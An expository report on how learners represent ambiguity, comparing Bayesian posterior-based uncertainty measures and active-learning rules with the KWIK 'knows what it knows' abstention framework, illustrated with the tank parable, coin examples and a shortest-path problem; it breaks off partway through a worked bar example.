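# Representing ambiguity in inductive learning: Bayesian posteriors and abstention with guarantees

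## When the data leave several hypotheses standing

Inductive learning means getting from particular examples to a general rule. A learner sees a limited number of cases with their outcomes, then has to predict the outcomes of new ones. Usually more than one rule fits the cases it has seen. It hardly matters which rule is true if they all give the same prediction for the next case, but if their predictions differ, the case is ambiguous and the learner needs a way to represent that. Bayesians attach a probability to each rule and measure ambiguity by how far the rules' predictions spread. In a rival approach, the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework that Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh published in 2008, the learner may output "I don't know", and there is a proven limit on how many times it will do so.

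The usual illustration is a story retold in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the story, the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well on so little training data that the researchers grew suspicious. They went back to the photographs and found that the network was sorting them by brightness, because every Soviet tank was in sunshine and every American tank was under cloud.

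This story is a parable, as Taylor and colleagues say. The writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found no primary source. The versions differ over the decade, the army, the number of photographs and even whether the classifier was a neural network. Taylor and colleagues credit the story to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the Dreyfuses' 1992 article introduces it as a "legend" and describes different classes, woods with tanks behind the trees and woods without. The story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that some fifty years earlier he had heard a talk about a network that detected tanks, and had stood up to suggest that it merely told bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone ever confirmed his suggestion.

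Gwern also thinks the story exaggerates the danger, since engineers now routinely vary the brightness of training images and a modern network would be unlikely to fail in this way. That is a fair point about how often such failures happen, but real cases exist. Gwern mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. Taylor and colleagues pass on an anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had photographed different kinds of insects on different days. A classifier told the insects apart with great accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

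### The tank example in exact terms

Two rules fit all the tank photographs. They part company only on the kinds of picture that nobody took.

| Picture | In the training data? | Label by tank type | Label by brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank in sun | Yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| US tank under cloud | Yes | US | US |
| US tank in sun | No | US | Soviet |
| Soviet tank under cloud | No | Soviet | US |

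A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule from inputs to outputs, here from pictures to labels, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of all the rules that the learner considers. Let it contain just the two in the table. The *version space* is the part of the class that the data have not ruled out. After a thousand photographs it still contains both rules, and another thousand in the same weather would change nothing. (When labels contain errors, a single mismatch is no reason to discard a rule. Taylor and colleagues therefore let hypotheses give probabilities, and describe learners that keep the ones under which the training data were sufficiently likely.)

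A Bayesian learner also puts weights on the rules. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing data. Bayes' rule computes the *posterior* by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed labels under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Both tank rules gave every observed label probability 1, so the multiplication has no effect. If the learner began with 0.9 on brightness, perhaps because brightness is simpler to compute, and 0.1 on tank type, it ends with the same weights.

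To predict, the learner averages over hypotheses by their posterior weight. The result is the *predictive probability*:

P(US | picture, data) = Σₕ P(h | data) × P(US | picture, h)

For a US tank in sunshine, the predicted probability of the label "US" is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A learner that must answer will say "Soviet", which is wrong if the operators care about tank type. A single label corrects this. If a person labels the sunny picture "US", the brightness rule's posterior weight falls to zero because it gave that label probability 0, and only the tank-type rule remains.

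*Abstention*, written ⊥ in the literature, is the output "I don't know". In the KWIK setting, the learner observes the outcome after abstaining, so abstaining on the sunny American tank is a way of asking for the missing label. It matters which pictures the learner asks about, because a learner that took the brightness rule for granted could ask about many photographs in middling light and locate the threshold between "bright" and "dim" very precisely without ever testing whether brightness determines the label.

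All of this depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true rule. If the class had contained only the brightness rule, the version space would have had one member and the posterior would have put all its weight on that rule. Neither would have shown any ambiguity about the sunny American tank, and the learner would have mislabelled it with complete confidence. Taylor and colleagues raise this difficulty for Bayesian classifiers in particular. Such a classifier becomes uncertain in the right places if it has a variable for how relevant light levels are to the label, but they think having the right variables is "quite difficult in practice".

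### Two coins

A learner can also be unsure of an outcome because of *noise*, meaning randomness that would remain even if it knew the true hypothesis. Suppose a gambler has two coins. She knows that the first is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, which she considers equally likely. Her predictive probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins.

Now she tosses each coin once, and both land heads. Her probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5 for the first coin, and would remain so after a million tosses. For the second coin, it is now 1. Her uncertainty about the first coin was all noise, while her uncertainty about the second was all ambiguity, which one toss removed.

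Her beliefs about the hypotheses distinguish the two situations, even though the predictive probability for a single toss is the same in both. The fair coin has only one hypothesis, so there are no differing predictions. For the other coin, heads has probability 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. *Posterior spread* is the difference between the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Measured as a variance, it is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the other, the largest possible value for a yes-or-no outcome.

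The gambler could also tell the coins apart without mentioning hypotheses, by writing down probabilities for pairs of tosses. Two heads in a row has probability 1/4 with the fair coin and 1/2 with the other, and heads then tails has probability 1/4 with the fair coin and 0 with the other. Taylor and colleagues point to a similar idea at the end of their discussion. Both KWIK and ordinary active learning (in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels) treat ambiguity as disagreement among hypotheses. A system could instead hold one joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries. It would then be uncertain only about answers, and the ambiguity would show up in how one answer changes the probabilities of the others.

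Outside the coin example, the informative observation may be hard to get. *Active learning for opaque predictors*, a short post introducing an open problem, describes a predictor that gives 50% to each of two hypotheses. The wrong hypothesis differs from the right one in only a few strategically chosen situations, and the first human answer in any of them eliminates the wrong hypothesis. But the predictor may make a great many decisions before it gets such an answer, so the practical problem is to find those situations early.

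### The question, and why it matters

Must a learner put out a separate signal of ambiguity, or is it enough to read the signal off its posterior?

In the coin case the posterior is enough, because the gambler has listed the right possibilities and has some reason for weighting them equally. The posterior is harder to trust in the tank case, because the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 came from a preference for simple rules and were never tested against any photograph. Suppose asking a human carries a loss of 1 and a wrong label a loss of 1,000. A learner minimising its expected loss should ask whenever its probability of error exceeds one in a thousand. With a weight of 0.1 on the tank-type rule, it asks about the sunny American tank, but it would have answered "Soviet" without asking if it had started with a weight of 0.0001. A learner that looks only at the version space asks in both cases, since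 two rules remain and they disagree.

The main issue is therefore whether a rule for abstaining, based on the posterior's information about ambiguity, can guarantee a limit on wrong answers and on questions for every sequence of cases the learner might meet. KWIK algorithms have such a guarantee under their assumptions. A Bayesian who wants to do without ⊥ has to say what the prior must be like for posterior spread to provide the same guarantee.

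Many uses of machine learning don't need this. A film recommender that is right 95% of the time is fine. MIRI's researchers had in mind systems for which one mistake could be a disaster, and they wanted a guarantee that after a certain period "the system makes zero significant mistakes". Paul Christiano quantified a similar worry in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* (2016). His imagined system answers 100,000 questions a day, a person has time to answer only one of them, and the day goes badly unless every prediction is acceptably good. If each prediction independently had a 99.999% chance of being good, about 37% of days would go well. Average accuracy is a poor guide in such a setting, and a worse one if the cases change in response to the system. Taylor and colleagues, for example, imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn that the classifier is in use.

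A learner can resolve ambiguity by asking a person, as long as the questions are few and worth asking. The difference between the two coins matters here, because a learner that asked whenever its predictive probability was near 0.5 would ask about the fair coin forever and learn nothing from the replies. Asking about every ambiguity can waste questions too. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system learning what its operators value. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. By the version-space standard, none of these questions is a mistake, since the training data left them all open. The problem grows quickly with the size of the hypothesis class. If pictures differ in twenty yes-or-no features and the learner admits every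 possible rule, each of the roughly one million combinations stays ambiguous until somebody labels it. To keep the number of questions manageable, a learner therefore needs to restrict or weight its rules, and the restriction or weighting may be wrong.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

The problem got its name at MIRI. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists "Ambiguity Identification" among its technical problems and asks how to find the dimensions that a training set neglects. They were concerned with systems that learn human values from examples. A training set might label many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering "bad", and the simplest rule that fits could favour human-shaped machines that mimic happiness. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the system to notice that the examples did not settle this and to ask its operators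 about cases that resembled the training data but differed along the neglected dimension. They also remarked that some ambiguities obviously matter more than others. Whether the human-shaped things are human, for example, matters more than whether there is a breeze. Soares's paper of the following year called the problem open and added the tanks example.

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues adopted the name, in the longer form "inductive ambiguity identification", for the first of their eight research topics. They broadened it from values to classification in general. They wanted robust techniques for detecting such ambiguity automatically and for querying the user "only when necessary". They considered this the same underlying challenge that Dario Amodei and colleagues had described that year as robustness to distributional change, which means behaving well on data unlike the training data.

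The agenda compares several existing methods, all of which have shortcomings. Bayesian classifiers track uncertainty automatically, but nobody had worked out under what conditions they identify the ambiguities that matter. KWIK learners answer only when the plausible hypotheses agree and otherwise output ⊥, as they would for a bright picture of an American tank. They have the kind of guarantee the agenda calls for, but it depended on realizability, and efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses.

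Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, compared the two approaches in a talk at the 2016 EA Global conference, published in writing the next year as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In the version of KWIK she describes, the correct answer to a question is itself a probability, and the learner loses if its answer is off by more than a small tolerance. For the fair coin, the correct answer is 0.5, so a learner that knows the coin is fair has no reason to abstain. For the other coin, the correct answer is 0 or 1, so 0.5 is too far off and the learner has to say ⊥.

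Taylor's main complaint about KWIK was its realizability assumption, because a learner can only consider hypotheses small enough for it to represent, and the actual universe is too large. She had been trying a Bayesian formulation in which the learner's prior is wrong in some unknown way but still contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives each possible rule at least a fixed share of the weight that the true prior would give it. The learner doesn't need to start with a list of rival models. Its prior can be divided into components in many ways, and the formulation assumes that at least one of these divisions contains a correct component. The learner should do well without knowing which component is correct. Taylor described the work as unfinished, with initial results suggesting that in some settings a learner could perform well and still avoid catastrophic behaviour. By the time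 of MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), she and two colleagues had turned to a related problem, in which a powerful inductive procedure gives rise to misaligned subagents.

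## The Bayesian view: the posterior already carries the ambiguity

A Bayesian learner has a weight for every hypothesis and a prediction from each. From these it can work out where the hypotheses disagree, by how much, and how valuable it would be to find out which one is right. Bayesians therefore see no need for a separate theory of "I don't know". Asking is another possible action, and the learner should ask when doing so has the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

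In symbols, let D be the data and wₕ the posterior weight of hypothesis h. Bayes' rule is

wₕ = P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D), where P(D) = Σₕ P(h) × P(D | h)

For a new case with two possible outcomes, let pₕ be the probability that hypothesis h gives to one of them, say heads. The predictive probability of heads is the weighted average p̄ = Σₕ wₕ pₕ. For both of the gambler's coins, p̄ was 0.5, and only the pₕ differed.

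### Noise and disagreement

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the law of total variance splits the learner's uncertainty about the toss into two parts:

total variance = noise + disagreement

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σₕ wₕ pₕ(1 − pₕ) + Σₕ wₕ (pₕ − p̄)²

The noise term is the average variance that would remain if the learner knew the true hypothesis. The disagreement term is the variance of predictions across hypotheses.

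Entropy splits in the same way. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the outcome is certain. Then

H(p̄) = Σₕ wₕ H(pₕ) + I

where I is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the hypothesis. This is the amount by which the learner's uncertainty about the outcome would fall, on average, if it learned the true hypothesis. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which uncertainty about the hypothesis would fall, on average, if the learner saw the outcome. It makes sense only for a learner that treats the true hypothesis as random, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accordingly calls it "a fundamentally Bayesian object".

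Here are both splits for the gambler's two coins and two more. The third coin lands the same way nine times in ten, but she doesn't know which way. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely for the fourth.

| Coin | Variance: noise + disagreement | Entropy in bits: noise + disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.25 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0 + 0.25 | 0 + 1 |
| 90% heads or 90% tails | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.47 + 0.53 |
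| Any bias, all equally likely | 0.17 + 0.08 | 0.72 + 0.28 |

The predictive probability of heads is 0.5 in every row, so the total variance is always 0.25 and the total entropy is always 1 bit. For yes-or-no outcomes, the choice of split makes little difference. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that it can matter for outcomes on a scale, because the variance split compares only the hypotheses' average predictions. Two hypotheses whose predictions have the same mean but very different shapes would count as agreeing.

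Machine-learning researchers usually call the noise part *aleatoric* uncertainty and the disagreement part *epistemic*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the pair with a weather forecaster. She may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from so little data that she hardly trusts the figure.

### Asking as a decision

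Suppose that a wrong answer costs C, a question costs c, and the person who replies is always right. If the learner answers for itself, it does best to give the most probable label. Its expected cost is then (1 − p_max) × C, where p_max is the largest predictive probability. So it should ask when

(1 − p_max) × C > c

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters and could reject doubtful ones.

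Chow's rule takes no account of where the uncertainty comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that the source may indeed be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide now. If a question costs less than half as much as an error, the gambler should ask about both of her coins, and go on asking about the fair one forever. That is reasonable if the person she asks can see how the coin landed. It is a waste if the person knows only which coin it is. In that case the reply is worth

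C × [(1 − p_max) − the average chance of error once the hypothesis is known]

For the fair coin this is C × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and for the coin with two heads or two tails it is C × (0.5 − 0). The expression still has the form of total uncertainty minus noise, but both are now measured as the chance of a mistake.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) starts from the idea that the unit of uncertainty can change with the purpose. It defines the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the smallest achievable expected loss, calculated from those beliefs, so the choice of loss determines the measure of uncertainty. If the loss is squared error, the measure is the variance. If the learner must state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the measure is the entropy.

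A reply can also help with later cases. Let V be the expected fall in future costs once the learner has updated on the answer. Decision theorists call this kind of quantity the expected value of sample information. If the reply settles the present case as well, the learner should ask when

(1 − p_max) × C + V > c

V is zero for the fair coin, and positive for the coin with two heads or two tails as long as more tosses remain.

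### Choosing what to ask

To compute V exactly, the learner would have to consider every possible answer to every possible question, update on it and plan from there, so active learners mostly use simpler scores. In *query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, the learner draws several hypotheses from those that fit the data and asks about cases on which this committee disagrees. A committee of two is enough. If the rules are noise-free, two members drawn independently from the posterior disagree about a case with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), twice the disagreement variance.

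In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed another score, which values an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior. This expected reduction is again the mutual information. As Tosh, Tec and Tansey (2022) explain in *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models*, entropy over hypotheses takes a lot of computation when the hypotheses are many and complicated. In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues used the symmetry of mutual information to compute the same number from the outcomes, which requires only H(p̄) and the average of H(pₕ). Their method, *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD), chooses the case with the highest mutual information, so it passes over fair coins, which a learner using H(p̄) alone would keep choosing.

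Neither score takes into account what the answers will be used for. Tosh and colleagues give the example of a linear model with d unknown coefficients, of which the scientist cares about k. Learning them all takes at least on the order of d observations, but a learner that targets the relevant ones can manage with about k if it has plenty of unlabelled cases to choose from. For their algorithm, the user supplies a distance between hypotheses that ignores irrelevant differences. The algorithm then looks for questions that shrink the average distance between two hypotheses drawn from the posterior. On a large set of cancer-drug experiments, it identified the effective drugs accurately after seeing a tenth of the data. This approach could reduce the questions about wind patterns that Soares's imagined value learner asks, but someone has to specify beforehand that wind doesn't matter.

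### What the posterior guarantees

If the learner carries out all of this exactly, no other policy has a lower expected loss. The expectation is over the learner's own prior. To estimate it, one would repeatedly draw a true hypothesis from the prior, draw data from that hypothesis, and run the learner, then average the loss over many such draws.

The other guarantee is *calibration*, which means that predictions a learner makes with 90% probability come true 90% of the time. Tosh and colleagues note that if the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data from that hypothesis, then the true hypothesis, given the data, is distributed according to the posterior. The predictive probabilities are therefore correct frequencies over the same imagined draws. Under Chow's rule, the learner answers only when its chance of error is at most c/C, so on average at most a fraction c/C of its answers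 are wrong. If an error is a thousand times as bad as a question, at most one answer in a thousand is wrong on average.

Philip Dawid proved a long-run version in 1982, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. His forecaster gives a probability for rain each day, sees whether it rains, and updates before the next forecast. If her probabilities are coherent, she must assign probability 1 to her forecasts being calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any selection of days that she picks by a rule using only what she knew at the time. But that probability is calculated under her own distribution, and if the weather follows a different one, her forecasts can be arbitrarily bad.

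### The tank case under two priors

The tank photographs show how much these guarantees help when the data don't determine which rule is right. The learner again sees an American tank in sunshine. The tank-type rule and the brightness rule are both noise-free, so all the uncertainty is disagreement between them.

| | Equal weights | 0.99 on brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability of "US" | 0.5 | 0.01 |
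| Disagreement, as mutual information | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Chance that a committee of two disagrees | 50% | 2% |
| Asks if an error costs more than | 2 questions | 100 questions |

More photographs of the same kind never move the learner from one column to the other. Young (2026) gives a minimal mathematical version of this situation in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit. All the training cases lie in one region, where the labels are coin flips independent of the bit. In a second region, the label equals the bit. The disagreement about a case from the second region stays at 1 bit however many training cases the learner has seen, but a single label from that region removes it.

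Waiting for an informative picture to turn up by chance is little use when such pictures are rare. If one photograph in 10,000 shows an American tank in sunshine, another thousand photographs have only about a 10% chance of including one, and a learner that started with equal weights will still have an expected disagreement of 0.90 bits. Young proves more generally that n further samples barely reduce the expected disagreement unless the share of informative cases is at least about 1/n.

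A learner that can ask for labels does much better, and the last row of the table understates the benefit because it counts only one picture. Suppose the learner expects N sunny American tanks and sees a label only when it asks for one. If it puts probability 0.99 on brightness and never asks, its expected loss is 0.01 × N × C. If it asks about the first tank, it loses c and learns how to classify the rest. So it asks if C is more than 100c/N. With a thousand such pictures ahead, asking is worthwhile even if an error is only a fifth as bad as a question. But nothing in the training data suggests that sunny American tanks are coming, so the learner has to get N from its prior too.

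Under a ranking such as BALD's, a case with a low score can still come first, since 0.08 bits is the highest score if every other case scores zero. In a richer class, other cases score above zero too, such as photographs in middling light that help to locate the brightness threshold. One of those can score close to a full bit, so the learner would reach the American tank only later.

With probability 0.99 on brightness, the learner calls every sunny American tank "Soviet" and assigns a 1% chance to being wrong. These answers are all right if the operators care about brightness and all wrong if they care about tank type. The 1% is therefore accurate only as an average over the two possibilities, and only one of them is true. Dawid's calibration theorem does not apply, because it assumes a forecaster who sees every outcome, and this learner sees none unless it asks. Ordinary checks would not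 expose the problem either, because held-out photographs from the same two days fit both rules perfectly. Young notes that in the hidden-bit construction, a predictor with the correct hedged probabilities passes every calibration test.

### Where the weights come from

Operators want a signal of ambiguity to warn them about a gap in the data. The gap is the same in both columns of the table, but the mutual information differs by a factor of twelve, entirely because of the prior. Critics of the Bayesian view regard this as its central weakness. The problem is worse if the learner prefers simple rules, as most do, because the unintended rule is often the simple one. Taylor and colleagues expected a classifier to find a boundary like brightness for this reason, and they list the design of realistic priors as an open research direction.

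Bayesians reply that every learner depends on judgements of this kind. A learner that works with a version space and no weights still needs a hypothesis class, and leaving a rule out of the class amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If the class admitted every rule, the learner would have to ask about everything. Bayesians think it is better to state the judgement in numbers that other people can read and dispute than to leave it implicit in the choice of a class. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, restates the old view of probability behind this reply. Uncertainty is personal, since one person may know the capital of Liberia and another may not, and a probability expresses a rational degree of belief whatever the cause of the uncertainty. On this view, 0.08 bits correctly describes what the learner believes, and an objection that it is too low is an objection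 to the 0.99.

The reply shows that both sides make assumptions, but the Bayesian assumes more. A version-space learner needs only to have the tank-type rule in its class, while a Bayesian also needs the rule to have enough weight. At stakes of a thousand to one on a single picture, that means a weight of more than 0.001. A cautious operator could set a minimum weight for every rule, but the weights must sum to one, so in a class of a million rules the minimum cannot be even 0.00001.

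### Does the split measure ambiguity?

So far this report has used mutual information as the measure of ambiguity without much justification. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes the entropy split as standard for active learning and for deciding when to withhold a prediction, but several groups have disputed what the split measures.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in effect compare the last coin in the earlier table with the second. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for someone who considers every bias equally likely and so seems to know nothing about the coin. It is 1 bit, the maximum, for someone who knows a good deal, having narrowed the coin down to two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses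 and is a poor measure of ignorance. They also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. A learner that knows nothing ought to have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty, but on a common scale that leaves zero for noise, even if the coin is noisy.

For a learner deciding whether to ask, conflict may well be the more useful quantity. One toss fully identifies a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but it reveals very little about a coin of unknown bias. Mutual information ranks questions by how much a single answer teaches, and it misleads only if taken as the amount still to be learned. Switching to variance does not remove the complaint. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a variance split on the grounds that it avoids the faults Wimmer and colleagues found. It avoids one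 of them, since shifting a range of possible biases up or down leaves its variance unchanged. But the disagreement variance is 0.08 for the coin of unknown bias and 0.25 for the other, so variance still ranks the two coins in the order that troubled Wimmer and colleagues.

Bickford Smith and colleagues dispute a different reading, that mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove. They show that it is at best an estimate of that part, and often a bad one. For the coin of unknown bias, the estimate before the first toss is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, the true reduction is zero, because endless tossing leaves the next toss as uncertain as ever. If it has two heads, the true reduction is 1 bit. The estimate is the average of the true reductions over the prior. In simulations with models simple enough for exact inference, Bickford Smith and colleagues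 found large errors when data were few, because the model could not yet simulate the data it would later receive.

In their active-learning experiments, BALD chose better data than predictive entropy did, even though predictive entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Their explanation is that BALD tracks how much the next observation will teach the learner about the model's parameters. They would drop the aleatoric–epistemic vocabulary and have researchers specify a loss, a learning method and a way of gathering data, which together determine how much of the uncertainty is reducible. They also warn that "uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model".

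Young's argument depends on how data is gathered. Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, and they measure it by mutual information. In the hidden-bit construction, mutual information is 1 bit, but the uncertainty that more data removes is zero if "more data" means more of the same kind. Young would therefore separate disagreement that more data of the same kind can remove from disagreement that only data from another source can remove. The mismatch is less of a problem for a learner that can query the specific case it is uncertain about, because the query is itself a way of getting data from another source. It is a problem for a system that responds to a high score by collecting more of the kind of data it already has.

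An observation can even create disagreement. In another of Young's examples, the hypothesis and the outcome are independent fair bits. Once a sensor reveals whether the two bits match, the hypothesis determines the outcome, and the mutual information between them rises from zero to 1 bit. The total uncertainty about the outcome has not changed, but it now counts as ambiguity instead of noise.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend the split by deriving it. They imagine drawing outcomes from the learner's own hypotheses and scoring the true probability, p*, against them. With squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the expected loss is

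(p̄ − p*)² + disagreement + noise

where the last two terms are those of the variance split. With logarithmic loss, the same derivation gives the entropy split and a corresponding first term. On their account the rival measures don't contradict one another, because each follows from a different loss.

The first term, which they call the bias, is the distance between the learner's averaged prediction and the truth. Suppose the operators do care about tank type, so that p* = 1 for the sunny American tank. With equal weights, the bias and the disagreement are both 0.25. With a weight of 0.99 on brightness, the bias is 0.98 and the disagreement is 0.01. The learner can compute the disagreement from its posterior, but it would need the right label to compute the bias.

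Alamri and colleagues report that two other groups writing in 2026 count this bias as part of epistemic uncertainty, and so regard the usual estimates as incomplete. Alamri and colleagues prefer to keep it separate, as a check against the world that no model can perform from the inside. Under either name, when a learner puts probability 0.99 on the wrong rule, nearly all of its expected loss comes from this bias, which cannot be detected from its posterior.

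## The KWIK view: answer only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

A learner that answers only when all the surviving rules agree will ask about the sunny American tank, even if its designers thought the tank-type rule was very unlikely. Li, Littman and Walsh turned this approach into a general framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) and published a longer journal version with Alexander Strehl in 2011.

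Li and colleagues came to KWIK from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and seeing what happens. Some algorithms with proven limits on how much experience they need, such as Rmax, kept track of which outcomes they could already predict accurately and which they couldn't. Li and colleagues asked what such an algorithm needs from its predictor. Every prediction has to be accurate, and the predictor may decline to predict only a limited number of times.

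### The protocol

A KWIK run goes as follows.

1. The learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ.
2. The environment chooses the true hypothesis h* from H. It may choose whichever is worst for the learner.
3. In each round the environment chooses an input x, again as unhelpfully as it likes, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs a prediction or ⊥. A prediction must be within ε of the correct output, h*(x), and a single one outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
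5. After ⊥, the learner observes the outcome, possibly with noise. After a prediction, it observes nothing.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of ⊥s in a run must be at most B(ε, δ), the KWIK bound. Ideally, this bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The definition allows a failure probability δ because noise can mislead any learner. For example, a fair coin sometimes lands heads twenty times in a row. δ applies to the whole run, so it is a much stricter standard than the error rate in Chow's rule. If an error is a thousand times as bad as a question, Chow's rule allows up to a thousand errors per million answers on average. With δ = 0.001, a KWIK learner has at most one chance in a thousand of making any error, however long the run.

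Li and colleagues let the environment choose any inputs, though it need not be hostile, because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next, often in complicated ways. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid a corridor stops getting data about it. Its inputs then don't come from a fixed distribution, so a guarantee that assumed one would not apply. A guarantee for every possible sequence of inputs covers any sequence the agent's actions produce.

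Step 5 also makes errors hard to correct. A learner that wrongly calls a sunny American tank "Soviet" gets no label back, so it will make the same mistake on the next one.

### The cheapest path

Li and colleagues introduce the framework with a small navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from one end of a network to the other by any of three paths. Each edge has a known cost vector of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are the same for every edge, but the agent doesn't know them. They are 1, 2 and 0, so an edge with the vector [1, 1, 1] costs 3. The agent sees the cost of each edge it crosses and wants to settle on the lowest-cost path after as few poor trips as possible.

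All three paths include four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1]. They differ in the rest.

| Path | Other edges | True cost | Estimate after one trip, with weights 1, 1, 1 | Cost that follows from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 | Unknown |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

(Li and colleagues at one point put the bottom path at 15, but their weights make it 14, which is also the figure they go on to use.)

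On its first trip the agent takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It sees that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. If it fits weights by ordinary least squares, a natural solution is 1, 1 and 1, which matches both observations exactly. Under those weights the middle path has the lowest predicted cost, so the agent takes it again and sees the same costs, which the weights already fit. It stays on the middle path forever, at a cost of 13, even though another path costs 12.

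A KWIK learner instead predicts a cost only when every set of weights consistent with its observations gives the same answer. The vector [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2. An edge with the vector [0, 0, 0] must cost nothing. The learner can therefore work out the total cost of the bottom path, which is 14. But no linear combination of the observed vectors makes [0, 0, 1], so the learner outputs ⊥ for the top path. The agent provisionally assumes that unknown edges cost zero, so it tries the top path on its second trip and finds that [0, 0, 1] does cost zero. Three independent vectors determine three weights, so the agent now knows every cost in the network and keeps to the top path.

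In a network where each edge is described by d numbers, an agent that works like this takes a suboptimal path at most d times. Each time, it learns the cost of a vector that it could not have calculated from the costs it had already seen, which can happen only d times.

Least squares is a weak comparison because it keeps a single guess and no record of what else would fit. A Bayesian agent would do better. Suppose that after the first trip it considers every value of the third weight between 0 and 2 equally likely, with the second and third weights summing to 2. The top path then has an expected cost of 14, which is 1 more than the cost of the middle path. But the top path has a one-in-four chance of being cheaper, and trying it would save an average of 0.125 on each later trip. The agent should therefore try it if more than eight trips will follow. With a prior that gave little probability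 to values below 0.5, it would need many more remaining trips to justify trying the top path, and with a prior that excluded those values it would never try it. The KWIK agent has no such prior and always explores on the second trip, even if that trip is its last and it can't use what it learns.

### Counting the "I don't know"s

The simplest KWIK algorithm is *memorization*. It outputs ⊥ for each new input, stores the answer, and repeats it if the same input returns. Without noise, its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. It does not use the hypothesis class and never generalises.

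*Enumeration* does use the hypothesis class. For each input, the algorithm collects the predictions of all the hypotheses in the version space. If they are all the same, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, receives the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Hypotheses that disagree can't all be right, so each ⊥ removes at least one. Once a single hypothesis is left, there can be no disagreement, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, which is at most once for the two tank rules.

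Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between memorization and enumeration with a bar. Suppose it has ten regulars, one of whom is an instigator and another a peacemaker. A fight breaks out exactly when the instigator is there and the peacemaker isn't. The owner knows this but doesn't know who the two are, and wants to predict whether a given group will have a fight. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so memorization might need that many ⊥s. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 89.

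With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses, and the owner's evenings might go like this:

- Ann and Bob come in. They will fight only if Cal is the peacemaker, which is possible but not certain, so the owner says ⊥. There is no fight, and the two hypotheses with Cal as peacemaker are gone.
- Ann and Cal come in. They will fight only if Bob is the peacemaker. The owner says ⊥ again, and this time there is a fight. Bob is the peacemaker, and either Ann or Cal is the instigator.
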